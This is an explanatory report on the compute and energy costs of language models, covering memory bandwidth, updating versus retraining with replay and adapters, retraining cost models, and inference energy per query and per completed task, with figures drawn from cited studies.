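Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processors. An H100 can move 3,350 GB per second. To generate a token for a single user, it has to read all 16 GB of the example model's weights, so it can't produce more than about 209 tokens per second, no matter how fast it does arithmetic. Four-bit weights would raise that limit about fourfold. A long conversation lowers the limit because the chip also has to read the cache. At about 122,500 tokens, the cache is as large as the 16-bit weights and the limit halves.

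Moving data still takes far more energy than calculating with it on an H100. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses figures of about 187 picojoules to fetch one 16-bit weight and about 1 picojoule for the two operations that use it.

Nvidia's monitoring software measures bandwidth use as the share of clock cycles in which data moves to or from memory, averaged over an interval. According to Nvidia's *Profiling* documentation, the highest share achievable in practice is about 80%, so a reading of 75% means the memory is almost fully occupied.

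### Who can run or modify a model

Training compute measures work that the developer has already done. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to repeat that work, but does need enough memory to hold them. Pre-training the example model takes about half a million H100-hours, yet its 4-bit version would run on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, and a hobbyist could fine-tune it on a gaming graphics card.

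Small organisations can fine-tune larger models too. For a model with 70 billion parameters, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests at least eight A100 chips for full fine-tuning, two for LoRA, and one 48 GB card for QLoRA. The full fine-tuning figure assumes 8 bytes per parameter. At the conventional 16 bytes, it would take 14 A100s with 80 GB each. Fine-tuning can add or remove behaviours, so each reduction in the memory needed lets more people change how an openly available model behaves.

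The main legal thresholds nevertheless count training operations. Memory would be a poor substitute because it is only weakly related to what a model can do. The example model takes 16 GB or 4 GB depending on its number format, with much the same abilities, so a developer could get under a limit in gigabytes by changing the format. Such a limit would also become outdated quickly. QLoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model by a factor of 16 without any change in hardware.

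Some chip rules do cover memory. In January 2026, the US government introduced case-by-case review for exports of certain advanced chips to China and Macau. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits both processing performance and memory bandwidth, with the bandwidth limit set at 6,500 GB per second. Nvidia's H200 is below both limits, but the B200, at 8,000 GB per second, exceeds the bandwidth limit. Exporters must also state how much memory is packaged with the chip, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that higher bandwidth makes it possible to train larger models and get more work out of each chip, which a limit on arithmetic speed alone would not capture.

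## What it costs to update a model instead of retraining it

Developers usually train a model's existing weights further when they want it to cover recent events, learn a new programming library or stop an unwanted behavior. The cost depends on the size of the change. Correcting a behavior may take a few million tokens, whereas the update to Apertus took about 4 trillion. Developers also update models repeatedly, so small updates can add up to a large share of the original training cost within a year. A small amount of post-training compute can improve a model far more than the same amount of pre-training compute would, as with OpenAI's o1.

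Updating a model brings some costs that hardly arise in a first training run. Training on new material can make a model worse at things it could already do, so developers often spend part of an update training it on old data again. They also have to test both old and new skills before every release, and keep earlier versions in case an update goes wrong.

### Operations in one update and in a year of updates

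When an update changes all the weights, the formula for pre-training still applies, but the token count has to include any old data that the developer mixes in:

**update compute ≈ 6 × P × (new tokens + replayed tokens)**

Training the example model on 100 billion new tokens takes 4.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.7% of the original pre-training. At 40% utilisation, this needs about 3,400 H100-hours, so a cluster of 1,000 chips would finish in about 3.4 hours. But 52 weekly updates of this size take 2.5 × 10²³ operations, or 35% of the original pre-training. If the developer replays one old token for every new one, the yearly total doubles to 69%.

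Adapters reduce the arithmetic by up to a third, because the computer doesn't have to work out how to change the frozen weights:

**adapter update compute ≈ 4 × P × (new tokens + replayed tokens)**

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools, derives this and adds the computation for the adapter. The computer can't skip the rest of the backward pass, because the error signal has to travel back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters in earlier ones. For a weight matrix with N rows and N columns, the adapter's two matrices add 6 × N × R multiply-and-add steps per token, where R is the adapter's rank, which sets its size. Each step is two operations, so the total is 4 + 12 × R ÷ N operations per parameter per token. When N is 4,096, the total is 4.05 at rank 16 and 4.75 at rank 256. With small adapters, the example update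 would take 3.2 × 10²¹ operations, and a year of such updates would take 23% as many operations as the original run.

Neither formula depends on how often the developer updates the model, so one update on 5.2 trillion tokens takes as many operations as 52 updates on 100 billion each. Frequent updates still cost more because each version needs its own tests and release. A test usually takes little computing. Generating 100 million tokens of answers takes 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 0.03% of one weekly update. Paying people to review the answers may cost more than the update.

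Going back to an earlier version can also take a lot of compute. Suppose the developer discovers in week 20 that the data for week 10 contained serious errors. Every later version builds on the faulty one, so fully removing the errors means returning to the week 9 weights and repeating eleven updates, which takes 5.3 × 10²² operations. Storing the old versions is easy by comparison, since a year of weekly copies at 16 GB each takes up 832 GB of disk space.

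### Forgetting, replay and the learning rate

Training adjusts a model's weights to fit the data it is currently processing. If that data contains no medieval history, nothing in the calculation preserves what the model had learned about the subject, and small changes made to fit other data gradually damage it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes as simple, widely used and often effective.

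*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of replay over many updates. The researchers divided a public archive of web pages into 114 monthly collections, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated them with each later month in turn. The main experiments used models with 3 billion parameters and up to 440 billion tokens in total. For comparison, the researchers also trained seven models from scratch, roughly one every two years, each on data from all the months available by then. Together, those seven models took 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times the 440 billion.

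The table shows how well models from each approach predicted web text they had not trained on, measured by perplexity (higher is worse). Each figure is an average over the whole period, relative to the last model trained from scratch, converted here from logarithms to percentages.

| Method | Total tokens | Text from earlier months | Text from the latest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates without replay | 440 billion | 8.5% worse | 1.1% better |
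| Half new data, half replay | 440 billion | 0.7% worse | 0.7% worse |
| Half replay, with smaller steps each month | 440 billion | 0.2% better | 1.6% worse |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | 440 billion | 0.1% worse | 4.5% worse |
| Retraining every two years | 1.16 trillion | 0.3% better | 3.8% worse |

Without replaying old data, the models kept up with new text but forgot the old. Drawing training data equally from every month almost eliminated forgetting, but by the hundredth month only 1% of the data in each update was new. Splitting each update evenly between new and old data worked better overall. Models updated this way matched or nearly matched the retrained models on old text and beat them on recent text, partly because a model retrained every two years is often out of date.

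The 2.6-fold saving depends on that retraining schedule and applies to a developer that needs a current model every month. The last model trained from scratch used only 220 billion tokens, so a developer that needed a single up-to-date model in July 2024 could have trained one with half the total compute of the updated model. Li and colleagues also ran the updates with 220 billion tokens in total. With half replay and smaller steps, those models were 2.5% worse on old text and 5.7% worse on recent text than the last model trained from scratch.

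Replay doesn't help with every subject. On older questions from a mathematics forum, updates without replay left the models 4.9% worse than the reference model, while heavy replay combined with smaller steps made them 2.8% better. On documentation for PyTorch, a software library released in 2016, models without replay were 2% better than the reference and those with heavy replay were 15% worse. Much of the replayed data came from before PyTorch existed. A developer that measures only one subject could therefore misjudge whether replay is worth the compute.

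Forgetting also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally lower it towards the end of pre-training so that the weights settle. To teach the model something new, they raise the rate again, which is called rewarming, and then lower it. Raising it too little slows learning, and raising it too much makes the model forget more.

Earlier studies recommended raising the learning rate back to about its pre-training level before an update. Li and colleagues got the best results on new text with a peak 30 times lower, probably because their updates were smaller and more frequent. Higher peaks made the models worse on both old and new text. Developers can't safely copy this setting from someone else's update, and every trial run needed to find a good one adds to the cost.

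Token counts can mislead when methods need different amounts of computation per token. Learning without forgetting and elastic weight consolidation both try to prevent forgetting without replay. Learning without forgetting penalises the model when its outputs differ from those of the previous version. This requires a forward pass through the old model as well, which raises the computation from six operations per parameter per token to about eight. Elastic weight consolidation resists changes to the weights that matter most for old data. Li and colleagues compared both methods with the others at the same number of tokens, without adjusting for the extra computation. Even so, learning without forgetting did not reduce forgetting, and elastic weight consolidation helped much less than replay.

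Developers may be able to replay less old data if they choose it more carefully. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm from flashcard software, which brings back each item at intervals that depend on how well the learner remembered it. In tests on Wikipedia articles and code, the method restored 5 to 37 percentage points of the accuracy on old knowledge that models had lost when trained only on new data. In larger models, it also preserved general abilities better than replaying old examples at random. A cost estimate for this method should include tracking which examples the model is forgetting.

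### Why heavily trained models learn less from an update

A well-trained model starts an update with an advantage but may improve more slowly. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured this in more than 450 training runs on models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They first trained each model on general web text, then on code or mathematics, and fitted a formula to the error that remained:

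**loss ≈ E + A × D₁^(−a) × D₂^(−b), where b = c − d × log D₁**

D₁ is the number of tokens in the original training and D₂ the number in the update. E is the error that no amount of data can remove, and A, a, c and d are constants. More original training lowers the loss at the start of the update, but it also makes b smaller, so each further token helps less. For example, doubling the update data removes 6.7% of the avoidable error if b is 0.10, but only 5.4% if b is 0.08. Mixing in 25% old data did not get rid of this effect.

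This matters for the example model, which has already processed 1,875 tokens per parameter. It is hard to say how much, because the formula comes from much smaller models originally trained on at most a few hundred billion tokens. The formula also predicts that, with a long enough update, a model with less original training would eventually overtake one with more. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover but found no clear evidence of it.

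Liew and Kato did find a case in which training a new model from scratch worked better. They used model growth, a method in which developers enlarge an existing model by duplicating its layers and then train the larger version. Their model, enlarged from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters, was ahead of a new 1-billion-parameter model at first, but with enough training the new model overtook it. This happened even though the comparison didn't count the enlarged model's original training.

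Image models show a similar problem. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) trained a small network to recognise 70 types of object, then added 30 more. They kept all the old images and measured how many training steps the network needed to match a new one trained on all 100 types. When they continued training the old network without other changes, it peaked at 65.3% accuracy and never matched the new network's 65.9%.

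The researchers then changed four parts of the training:

- They shrank the old weights to 40% of their size and added a little random noise, which makes a network easier to change.
- They penalised weights for moving far from their starting values.
- They showed the network fewer of the easiest and hardest old images.
- They lowered the learning rate over a shorter period.

The headline result is that the updated network matched the new one with up to 2.7 times less computation, and one table shows a 5.3-fold saving with the shortest schedule. But some of these changes also help a network trained from scratch, so leaving them out of the baseline can make updating look better than it is. When the researchers gave the new network the same penalty on its weights, the 5.3-fold saving fell to 4.3.

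The saving also shrank as the share of new material grew. With a schedule half the normal length, it was 2.65-fold when 10 of the 100 types were new and 2.3-fold when 70 were. With the shortest schedule and 70 new types, the updated network never matched the new one. These were small image classifiers, so the exact ratios may not apply to language models. But the experiment gives a good definition of the saving as the cost of retraining divided by the cost of reaching the same accuracy through an update.

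### When adapters run out of room

Thinking Machines suggests that sources disagree about the quality of adapters because an adapter matches full fine-tuning only until the data contains more information than the adapter can store.

The article tested this with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512 on several Llama and Qwen models. On typical fine-tuning data, large adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Smaller ones kept pace at first, then fell behind, with the smallest falling behind soonest. Adapters also had to cover all the layers, since those attached only to the attention matrices did worse even with the same number of parameters. With large batches, where the model processes many examples before each weight change, adapters fell behind regardless of rank.

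Based on the article's figures, a rank-256 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, the example model, could memorise roughly 1.4 billion tokens. The adapter has 0.7 billion parameters. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a typical token carries about 1 bit of information for the model to learn. The weekly update has 100 billion tokens, about 70 times what the adapter could memorise. A model can learn from data without memorising it, so this comparison overstates the problem, but an update of that size is still much closer to pre-training than to the fine-tuning in which adapters do well.

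Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can work with very small adapters. In the common methods, the model gets one score for a whole answer, which carries about 1 bit of information however long the answer is. In one of the article's experiments, the model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, giving at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter, with 3 million parameters, had more than enough capacity for this and matched full fine-tuning. By the same reasoning, the example model's reinforcement learning run, with 16 million attempts, would need an adapter of only about rank 3. The saving in operations is smaller in reinforcement learning, because adapters don't reduce the computation needed to generate the answers.

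Matching test scores don't prove that two updated models are equivalent. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2025) that LoRA and full fine-tuning change the structure of a model's weight matrices in very different ways. A LoRA-adapted model that matches a fully fine-tuned one on a test of new skills may therefore behave differently on other tasks, so the developer can't rely on the fully fine-tuned model's old test results.

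### Retraining on a schedule or when the data changes

Many companies retrain at fixed intervals whether or not anything has changed. They could instead run a drift detector, a program that compares incoming data with the training data and flags the model for retraining when they differ enough.

Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, measured how much energy this saves. They used three public datasets to predict hard drive failures at the storage company Backblaze and computing job failures at Alibaba and Google. Their models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are far smaller than language models. They retrained the models monthly, weekly or daily, depending on the dataset, and compared this with retraining triggered by each of three drift detectors. They also compared training on all past data with training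 on a fixed-length window of recent data.

Using only recent data saved up to 25% of the energy. Accuracy was the same for Backblaze, about 1% higher for Alibaba and up to 1.5% lower for Google. Both options trained a new model from scratch, so the saving came from using less data and can't be compared with the savings from continuing to train existing weights.

The results for triggered retraining were more mixed. These figures cover the best detector for each dataset, including the energy the detector itself used:

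| Dataset | Period | Fixed schedule (kJ) | Best detector (kJ) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze | 6 months | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6% |
| Alibaba | 1 month | 191.3 | 106.9 | 44% |
| Google | 2 weeks | 427.0 | 393.7 | 8% |

The detectors themselves used less than 4% of the energy for training and detection combined. One detected no change in the Alibaba data, so the model was never retrained and its accuracy fell at least 4% behind the others, though the same detector was the best one for the Google data. Two others were so sensitive to changes in the Google data that using them took more energy than daily retraining.

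An operator choosing a detector in advance might therefore save much less than the table suggests, or lose accuracy without noticing. The yearly savings are also less certain than the measurements, because the researchers extrapolated them from periods as short as two weeks. The amounts of energy are tiny. A month of scheduled retraining for Alibaba took about 53 watt-hours, less than an H100 uses in five minutes. For models this small, the staff time needed to choose and maintain a detector could easily cost more than the electricity saved.

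### Deciding whether an update is worth its cost

A drift detector can tell an operator that the data has changed, but not whether retraining would pay for itself. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat this as a trade-off between two costs. Over a fixed number of periods, the operator pays for every retraining and for every mistake:

**total cost = e × N × (α × number of retrainings + sum of error rates)**

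Here e is the cost of one mistake, N is the number of predictions in each period, and α is the cost of one retraining divided by e × N. An α of 1 means one retraining costs as much as getting every prediction in a period wrong.

Suppose the example model answers a million questions a week, each wrong answer costs its operator one cent, and an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent. These prices are invented. The weekly update then costs $6,800 and α is 0.68. If the improvement lasts a year, the update pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by 1.3 percentage points. If testing and review add $20,000, it has to lower the error rate by 5.2 points. Full retraining would cost about $1 million and could not pay for itself within a year even if it eliminated all mistakes, because answering every question wrongly for a year would cost only $520,000.

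Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile:

**maximum retrainings = T − √(α ÷ L)**

T is the number of periods, and L is the most that one additional period of data can change the error rate. If the result is below 1, the operator should not retrain at all. With 52 weeks and an L of 1 percentage point, the result is below 1 only when α is above 26. This limit is loose, because retraining is already pointless at an α of about 7. A model retrained in week 26 can be at most 26 percentage points better than the original and has 27 weeks of use left, so it can save at most about seven weeks' worth of wrong answers, and retraining in any other week can't save more.

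In practice, the operator doesn't know how accurate future models will be. Regol and colleagues forecast that accuracy, and the uncertainty in it, from the records of a few past models. Their method retrains when a cautious estimate of the total cost is lower with retraining than without. They compared it with drift detectors and CARA, an earlier cost-based method, on seven datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays and photographs of wild animals.

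The electricity data shows the difference most clearly. When retraining was expensive (α = 0.9), the best schedule in hindsight had no retraining. The new method retrained 0.1 times per trial on average, while a standard drift detector retrained once. When retraining was cheap (α = 0.1), the best schedule had 5.6 retrainings and the new method had 2.5. The detector still retrained only once because it doesn't take cost into account, so it can retrain too often when retraining is expensive and too rarely when it is cheap.

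The new method had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA narrowly beat it on flight delays, but the differences were negligible on some datasets. Most of the models were small and cheap to train, so the experiments don't show how well anyone can forecast the benefit of updating a large language model, when there may be only a few earlier versions to learn from.

All this assumes that the operator knows what retraining will cost. The operator can calculate that in advance with the formula if the update uses a fixed number of tokens. The cost is harder to predict if the developer plans to train until the model reaches a certain accuracy, because nobody knows how many passes through the data that will take.

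Sangarya, Bradford and Kim (2024), in *Estimating Environmental Cost Throughout Model's Adaptive Life Cycle*, propose a method called PreIndex for predicting the cost of updating a model. It runs the existing model once on the new data and measures how far the network's internal values shift when it processes an altered image instead of the original, and how badly the network now confuses classes it used to separate. PreIndex combines these measurements into a score, which it lowers for noise that affects only scattered pixels because such noise is easier to adapt to.

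The researchers altered images with six kinds of noise at nine strengths, then retrained several networks until they reached a set accuracy. On one standard dataset, the rank correlation between PreIndex and the number of passes through the data ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 across networks, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. PreIndex also correlated with energy use and carbon emissions.

PreIndex is thus useful for ranking possible updates by the resources they need, but it doesn't directly estimate their energy use in kilowatt-hours. It also requires matching pairs of original and altered images, which have no obvious equivalent when a language model is updated with last week's news. The forward pass needed for the prediction would take 1.6 × 10²¹ operations if it covered all 100 billion tokens of the example update, a third as many as the update itself, so a developer would have to use a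 small sample. The forward pass is a smaller share of the total for image models, which usually go through the same data many times in training.

### Comparing a year of updates with full retraining

Many of the savings above depend on which comparison the researchers chose. A fair comparison sets a target that both the update and the retraining must reach, with separate scores for new material and old skills. Otherwise an update can look cheap because the model has forgotten things nobody tested. The update should be compared with a full retraining on the old and new data together, using equally good training methods.

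The costs of updating and retraining should both include replayed data, any extra passes through older versions, trial runs to find a suitable learning rate, and testing. Researchers often leave out the cost of storing old data, which seems reasonable because Verwimp and colleagues estimate that the disks for a large image collection cost about a fiftieth as much as training one large model on it. A developer deciding whether to update or retrain should exclude the original training run from both costs, because it has already paid for that run.

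A comparison should count the costs of both options over the same period, such as a year, because the costs of repeated updates add up. *Sustainability of TSFM Deployment and Pretraining* (2026) gives a cost model of this kind for programs that make forecasts from past measurements, with separate terms for initial training, each later retraining, each adapter update and each forecast. The forecast term matters if the options differ in running costs. For example, one of the small models in the paper is cheap to retrain but has to run 24 times to produce a one-day forecast.

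For the example model, suppose that 100 billion new tokens arrive every week, or 5.2 trillion in a year:

| Plan for the year | Tokens processed (trillions) | Operations | Share of original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 updates, new data only | 5.2 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 35% |
| 52 updates, half replay | 10.4 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 69% |
| One full retraining at the end | 20.2 | 9.7 × 10²³ | 135% |
| Four quarterly full retrainings | 73 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 487% |
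| 52 weekly full retrainings | 918 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 6,120% |

Updates with half replay take 1/88 of the compute of weekly retraining, but hardly any developer would retrain a large model every week. Compared with one retraining at the end of the year, they save only about half the compute, and that saving disappears if each update needs 288 billion replayed tokens for every 100 billion new ones. The table counts only arithmetic, so it doesn't show whether the five plans would produce equally good models.

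Full retraining can be better than updating when users need a new version only once a year and forgetting is hard to control. A single retraining may then cost little more than a year of updates and avoid the damage that builds up from them. Retraining may also be better when most of the data is new, as in the image experiment with 70 new types of object, or when the developer wants a much larger model, as in Liew and Kato's growth experiment.

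A retrained model may also perform better. On 22 general tests of knowledge and language, the retrained models in Li and colleagues' study averaged 50.6, against 50.1 for the best updated model. They also did better on documentation for NumPy, an older software library. Part of the gap may come from the updated models' starting model, which was trained only on web pages from May 2013. When the researchers trained that same model on all the later months at once, it still scored only 49.9.

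A developer may also need to remove data, for instance because a licence has expired. Leaving the data out of future replay doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. Retraining without the data does, but removing even a single document this way can cost as much as the original training run.

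## What it costs to run a model

Each request adds to the cost of running a model. The amount depends on the length of the prompt and the answer, and on how many other people are using the same chips. A single chat reply uses very little energy, but a popular model may produce billions of them, and an agent can use hundreds of times as much energy on one task as a chat reply does.

### Prefill and decode

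A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and stores their keys and values in the KV cache. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Both phases consist of forward passes, so each token takes two operations per parameter, plus the work of attention:

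**operations per token ≈ 2 × P + 4 × layers × width × earlier tokens**

The example model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. To process a token, it performs 16 billion operations with its weights, plus about 524,000 attention operations for each earlier token. Attention adds 3% when there are 1,000 earlier tokens, and takes as many operations as the weights when there are about 30,500.

Processing a 500-token prompt and generating a 500-token answer each take about 8 × 10¹² operations. At 40% utilisation, an H100 processes the prompt in 0.02 seconds. Generating the answer takes at least 2.4 seconds if the chip is serving a single user, because the chip has to read all 16 GB of weights from memory for every token.

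### When use overtakes training

If D is the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens the model processes in use, use has taken as many operations as training when:

**2 × P × T = 6 × P × D, so T = 3 × D**

The number of parameters cancels out. The example model reaches this point after 45 trillion tokens, or 45 billion uses of 1,000 tokens each. That takes 45 days at a billion uses a day, or 123 years at a million a day. If longer answers raise each use to 5,000 tokens, the model reaches it after 9 billion uses.

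A year of weekly updates with half replay adds 10.4 trillion training tokens. This raises the amount of use needed to match the total training compute to about 76 trillion tokens. Legal thresholds based on training compute don't count customers' use of a model.

### Why operations are a poor guide to energy

Servers usually generate answers for many users at once, which engineers call batching. The chip reads the weights once and applies them to one token from each conversation. It still has to read each conversation's cache separately.

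The table shows the effect for the example model on one H100, which moves 3,350 GB per second. It assumes that memory traffic alone limits the speed and that the chip draws its full 700 watts. Real speeds are lower, and power draw often is too.

| Conversations at once | Tokens in each | Operations per token (billions) | Tokens per second, all users | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 16.5 | 208 | 3.4 |
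| 100 | 1,000 | 16.5 | 11,500 | 0.06 |
| 61 | 8,000 | 20.2 | 2,550 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 128,000 | 83.1 | 152 | 4.6 |

The first two rows have the same operation count, but their energy use differs by a factor of about 55. Long conversations raise the energy per token because the chip has more cache to read and fewer conversations fit in its memory.

Measurements show the same pattern. When Chkir and colleagues increased the batch from one request to eight on an A100, energy per token fell by up to 87%, close to the maximum of 87.5% that would occur if generating eight tokens together took no more energy than generating one. Larger batches bring smaller gains. *Where Do the Joules Go?*, a study from the ML.ENERGY Initiative at the University of Michigan, found three- to fivefold savings from batching on H100s and B200s.

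More memory can save energy by letting a system process more requests at once. One H100 could handle only 64 simultaneous requests with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. Two could handle 2,048, and the lowest achievable energy per token fell by 68%. Using 8-bit numbers saved energy only with large batches. With 8 to 16 requests at once, the 8-bit models used 13% to 56% more energy than the 16-bit ones, partly because the chip had to convert numbers between formats.

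Operation counts are also a poor way to compare the energy use of different models. Niu and colleagues found that energy per token rose 7.3-fold between Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. This is far less than the 70-fold rise in parameters, although they describe it as faster. In the ML.ENERGY tests, a dense model with 32 billion parameters used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, while performing about ten times as many operations. Another mixture-of-experts model, with 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters active, used more energy than the dense model despite doing less arithmetic, because it needed more chips to hold its weights.

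Anyone who converts operations into energy has to guess the chips' utilisation, the share of their peak speed at which they run. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* starts from about 10¹⁴ operations for a query and assumes 10% utilisation, so an H100 needs about one second. At up to 1,500 watts per chip, including servers and cooling, the query uses at most 0.42 Wh. That figure would double at 5% utilisation and halve at 20%. Power also varies with the work, and *TokenJoule* (2026), which models the energy of training and inference, found that no single average power converts running time into energy.

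An operation count also leaves out the energy used by servers waiting for requests, which is about a twelfth of the 0.24 Wh used for Google's median prompt.

These factors change how many requests it takes for the energy spent running a model to match the energy spent training it. Pre-training the example model takes about 354 MWh of chip energy, assuming the chips run at full power. One published measurement for an 8-billion-parameter model is 0.0093 Wh per request, with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At that rate, use would match pre-training after about 38 billion requests. With one user at a time, as in the first row of the table, it would take about 760 million.

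### Context length and attention design

Chkir and colleagues measured how decode energy grows with the context, the text the model has already processed. They tested four small models with contexts of 128 to 1,800 tokens. Energy per token rose by 17% to 18% in OPT-1.3B and Phi-3 Mini, where every attention head has its own keys and values, but by only 3% to 4% in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, where several heads share them.

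Shared keys and values, together with the model's size, are enough to explain Mistral's result. In a model with Mistral's cache design, an extra 1,672 tokens add about 0.2 GB to the roughly 15 GB that the chip reads for each token anyway. The researchers attribute part of the result to sliding-window attention, which limits attention to the most recent tokens. But Mistral's window is 4,096 tokens, longer than any context in the tests, so it can't have made a difference.

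The smaller differences are also uncertain. At the same context length and batch size, Gemma used 2.33 joules per token in one experiment and 3.67 in another, a gap much larger than the effect of context length. The result for OPT is more reliable because two experiments gave nearly the same figures.

Sharing keys and values helps more as the batch grows. A batch of eight cut OPT's energy per token by 84% at 128 tokens but by only 67% at 1,800, because each conversation has its own large cache at that length. The savings for Gemma and Mistral stayed above 82%. These tests used far shorter contexts than the contexts of over 100,000 tokens that coding agents use, where the cache can be larger than the weights.

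### Splitting a request's energy into parts

In *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, published in July 2026, Vartziotis and colleagues estimate a request's energy without measuring it. They add four parts:

- arithmetic
- reading the weights from memory
- writing new keys and values to the cache
- reading the cache for attention

The last three depend on the number of bits moved, multiplied by factors for how often the chip can reuse data and how inefficiently it uses its memory.

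Splitting the energy this way shows why long answers use so much of it. Arithmetic and cache writes grow in proportion to the number of tokens, and the method counts reading the weights as a fixed amount per request. Cache reads grow faster than the number of tokens, because the model reads the cached entries for all earlier tokens each time it generates a new one. A 500-token answer to a 500-token prompt requires about 375,000 of these reads. A 5,000-token answer to the same prompt is 10 times as long but requires about 15 million reads, 40 times as many.

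The estimates differed from measured values by 5% to 27% for four models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the estimate was 0.0118 Wh and the measured value was 0.0093 Wh. The researchers had used the same measurements to choose their factors, so this comparison isn't an independent test.

The method's breakdown of energy use is less reliable than its total. The method assumes six operations per parameter per token, which is the figure for training, so it attributes 59% of the 8-billion-parameter model's energy to arithmetic. If it used the correct figure for running a model, two, and nothing else changed, that share would be 32%. The equations also ignore that attention heads share keys and values, which would make the estimated cache reads four times too large for the example model.

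### Half a watt-hour or several

The most detailed public estimate for large commercial services comes from Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, which appeared in the journal *Joule* in 2026. All of them work at Microsoft. They start from the speed of a whole server:

**energy per query = server power × PUE × output tokens ÷ tokens per second**

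For example, a busy server that draws 7.1 kilowatts and generates 2,000 tokens a second takes 0.15 seconds to produce a 300-token answer. With a PUE of 1.2, the answer uses about 0.36 Wh.

The researchers didn't know the exact values for any real service, so they drew 10,000 random combinations of values from plausible ranges. Server power averaged about 70% of the maximum, and PUE mostly fell between 1.05 and 1.40. The speeds came from published benchmarks of fully loaded H100 servers using 8-bit numbers. Prompts had 500 tokens, and half of the answers were shorter than 300 tokens.

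Three open models with more than 200 billion parameters used a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with the middle half of results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. When the median answer grew to 5,000 tokens, as it does with reasoning, median energy use rose to 3.91 Wh per query, with the middle half between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh.

These medians understate total demand. The researchers estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day use 0.73 GWh, including 31% extra for uneven demand, spare servers and networking. Without this extra, the mean is about 0.56 Wh per query, nearly twice the median, because a few long answers use much of the energy. If a tenth of the queries involve long reasoning, the daily total rises to 1.7 GWh.

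Some of the estimates can be compared with measurements from ML.ENERGY's public leaderboard:

| Model and type of query | Estimate (Wh) | Middle half of estimates | ML.ENERGY (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, ordinary | 0.09 | 0.05–0.17 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, ordinary | 0.39 | 0.19–0.68 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1, long reasoning | 10.6 | 4.29–21.7 | 20.9 |

ML.ENERGY measures only the AI chips, while the estimates also cover the server and the building, so its lower measurements for the Llama models are expected. The DeepSeek figure is harder to interpret. ML.ENERGY measured 7.45 Wh on B200 chips, and Oviedo and colleagues multiplied this by 2.8 because a B200 generates tokens 2.8 times as fast as an H100. But a B200 also draws more power, so the energy saving is smaller than the gain in speed. ML.ENERGY's tests found a median saving of 35%, which would put the H100 figure at about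 11.5 Wh. The measured answers were also more than twice as long as the median length in the estimate. The comparison suggests only that the estimates are probably right to within a factor of two or three.

Oviedo and colleagues' estimates are weakest for long answers and long prompts. In them, a roughly 17-fold increase in answer length raises energy only 13-fold. When ML.ENERGY ran Qwen 3 32B with and without reasoning, energy rose faster than answer length. Reasoning answers had 11 times as many tokens but used 23 times as much energy (2,192 joules against 95), because their larger caches left room for fewer requests at once. Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates ignore the slowdown in very long answers.

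Their main results also leave out long prompts. In one of the benchmarks they used, a server running Llama 3.1 405B generated 3,662 tokens a second with 500-token prompts and 370 with 20,000-token prompts, for answers of the same length. At the same power, each answer would take about ten times as much energy with the longer prompts. Even the speed for short prompts is uncertain, since a second benchmark of the same model on eight H100s measured 2,050 tokens a second.

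Oviedo and colleagues argue that many public estimates of energy use per request are 4 to 20 times too high because they come from systems that don't batch requests. One benchmark gives about 1 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with their estimate of 0.09 Wh. The criticism is fair when people apply such figures to ChatGPT or Gemini. But a hospital that runs a model on its own machine for a few staff processes requests almost one at a time, so the higher figure may suit it better.

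### Cost per completed task

A cost per token makes a model look cheap even if it needs thousands of tokens to answer a simple question. A cost per prompt hides how often the user has to ask again. In Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, the proposed alternative is energy per completed task, including retries, tool use and every model call behind a single request:

**cost per completed task = cost of all attempts ÷ number of tasks completed**

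If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and someone checks every attempt at a cost of v, the average cost per completed task is (c + v) ÷ p. Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a large one costs 5 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. Without checking, the small model is cheaper, at 2 cents per completed task against 5.6. If checking each attempt takes 20 cents' worth of a person's time, the large model is cheaper, at 28 cents against 42. In practice, staff time often costs more than computing.

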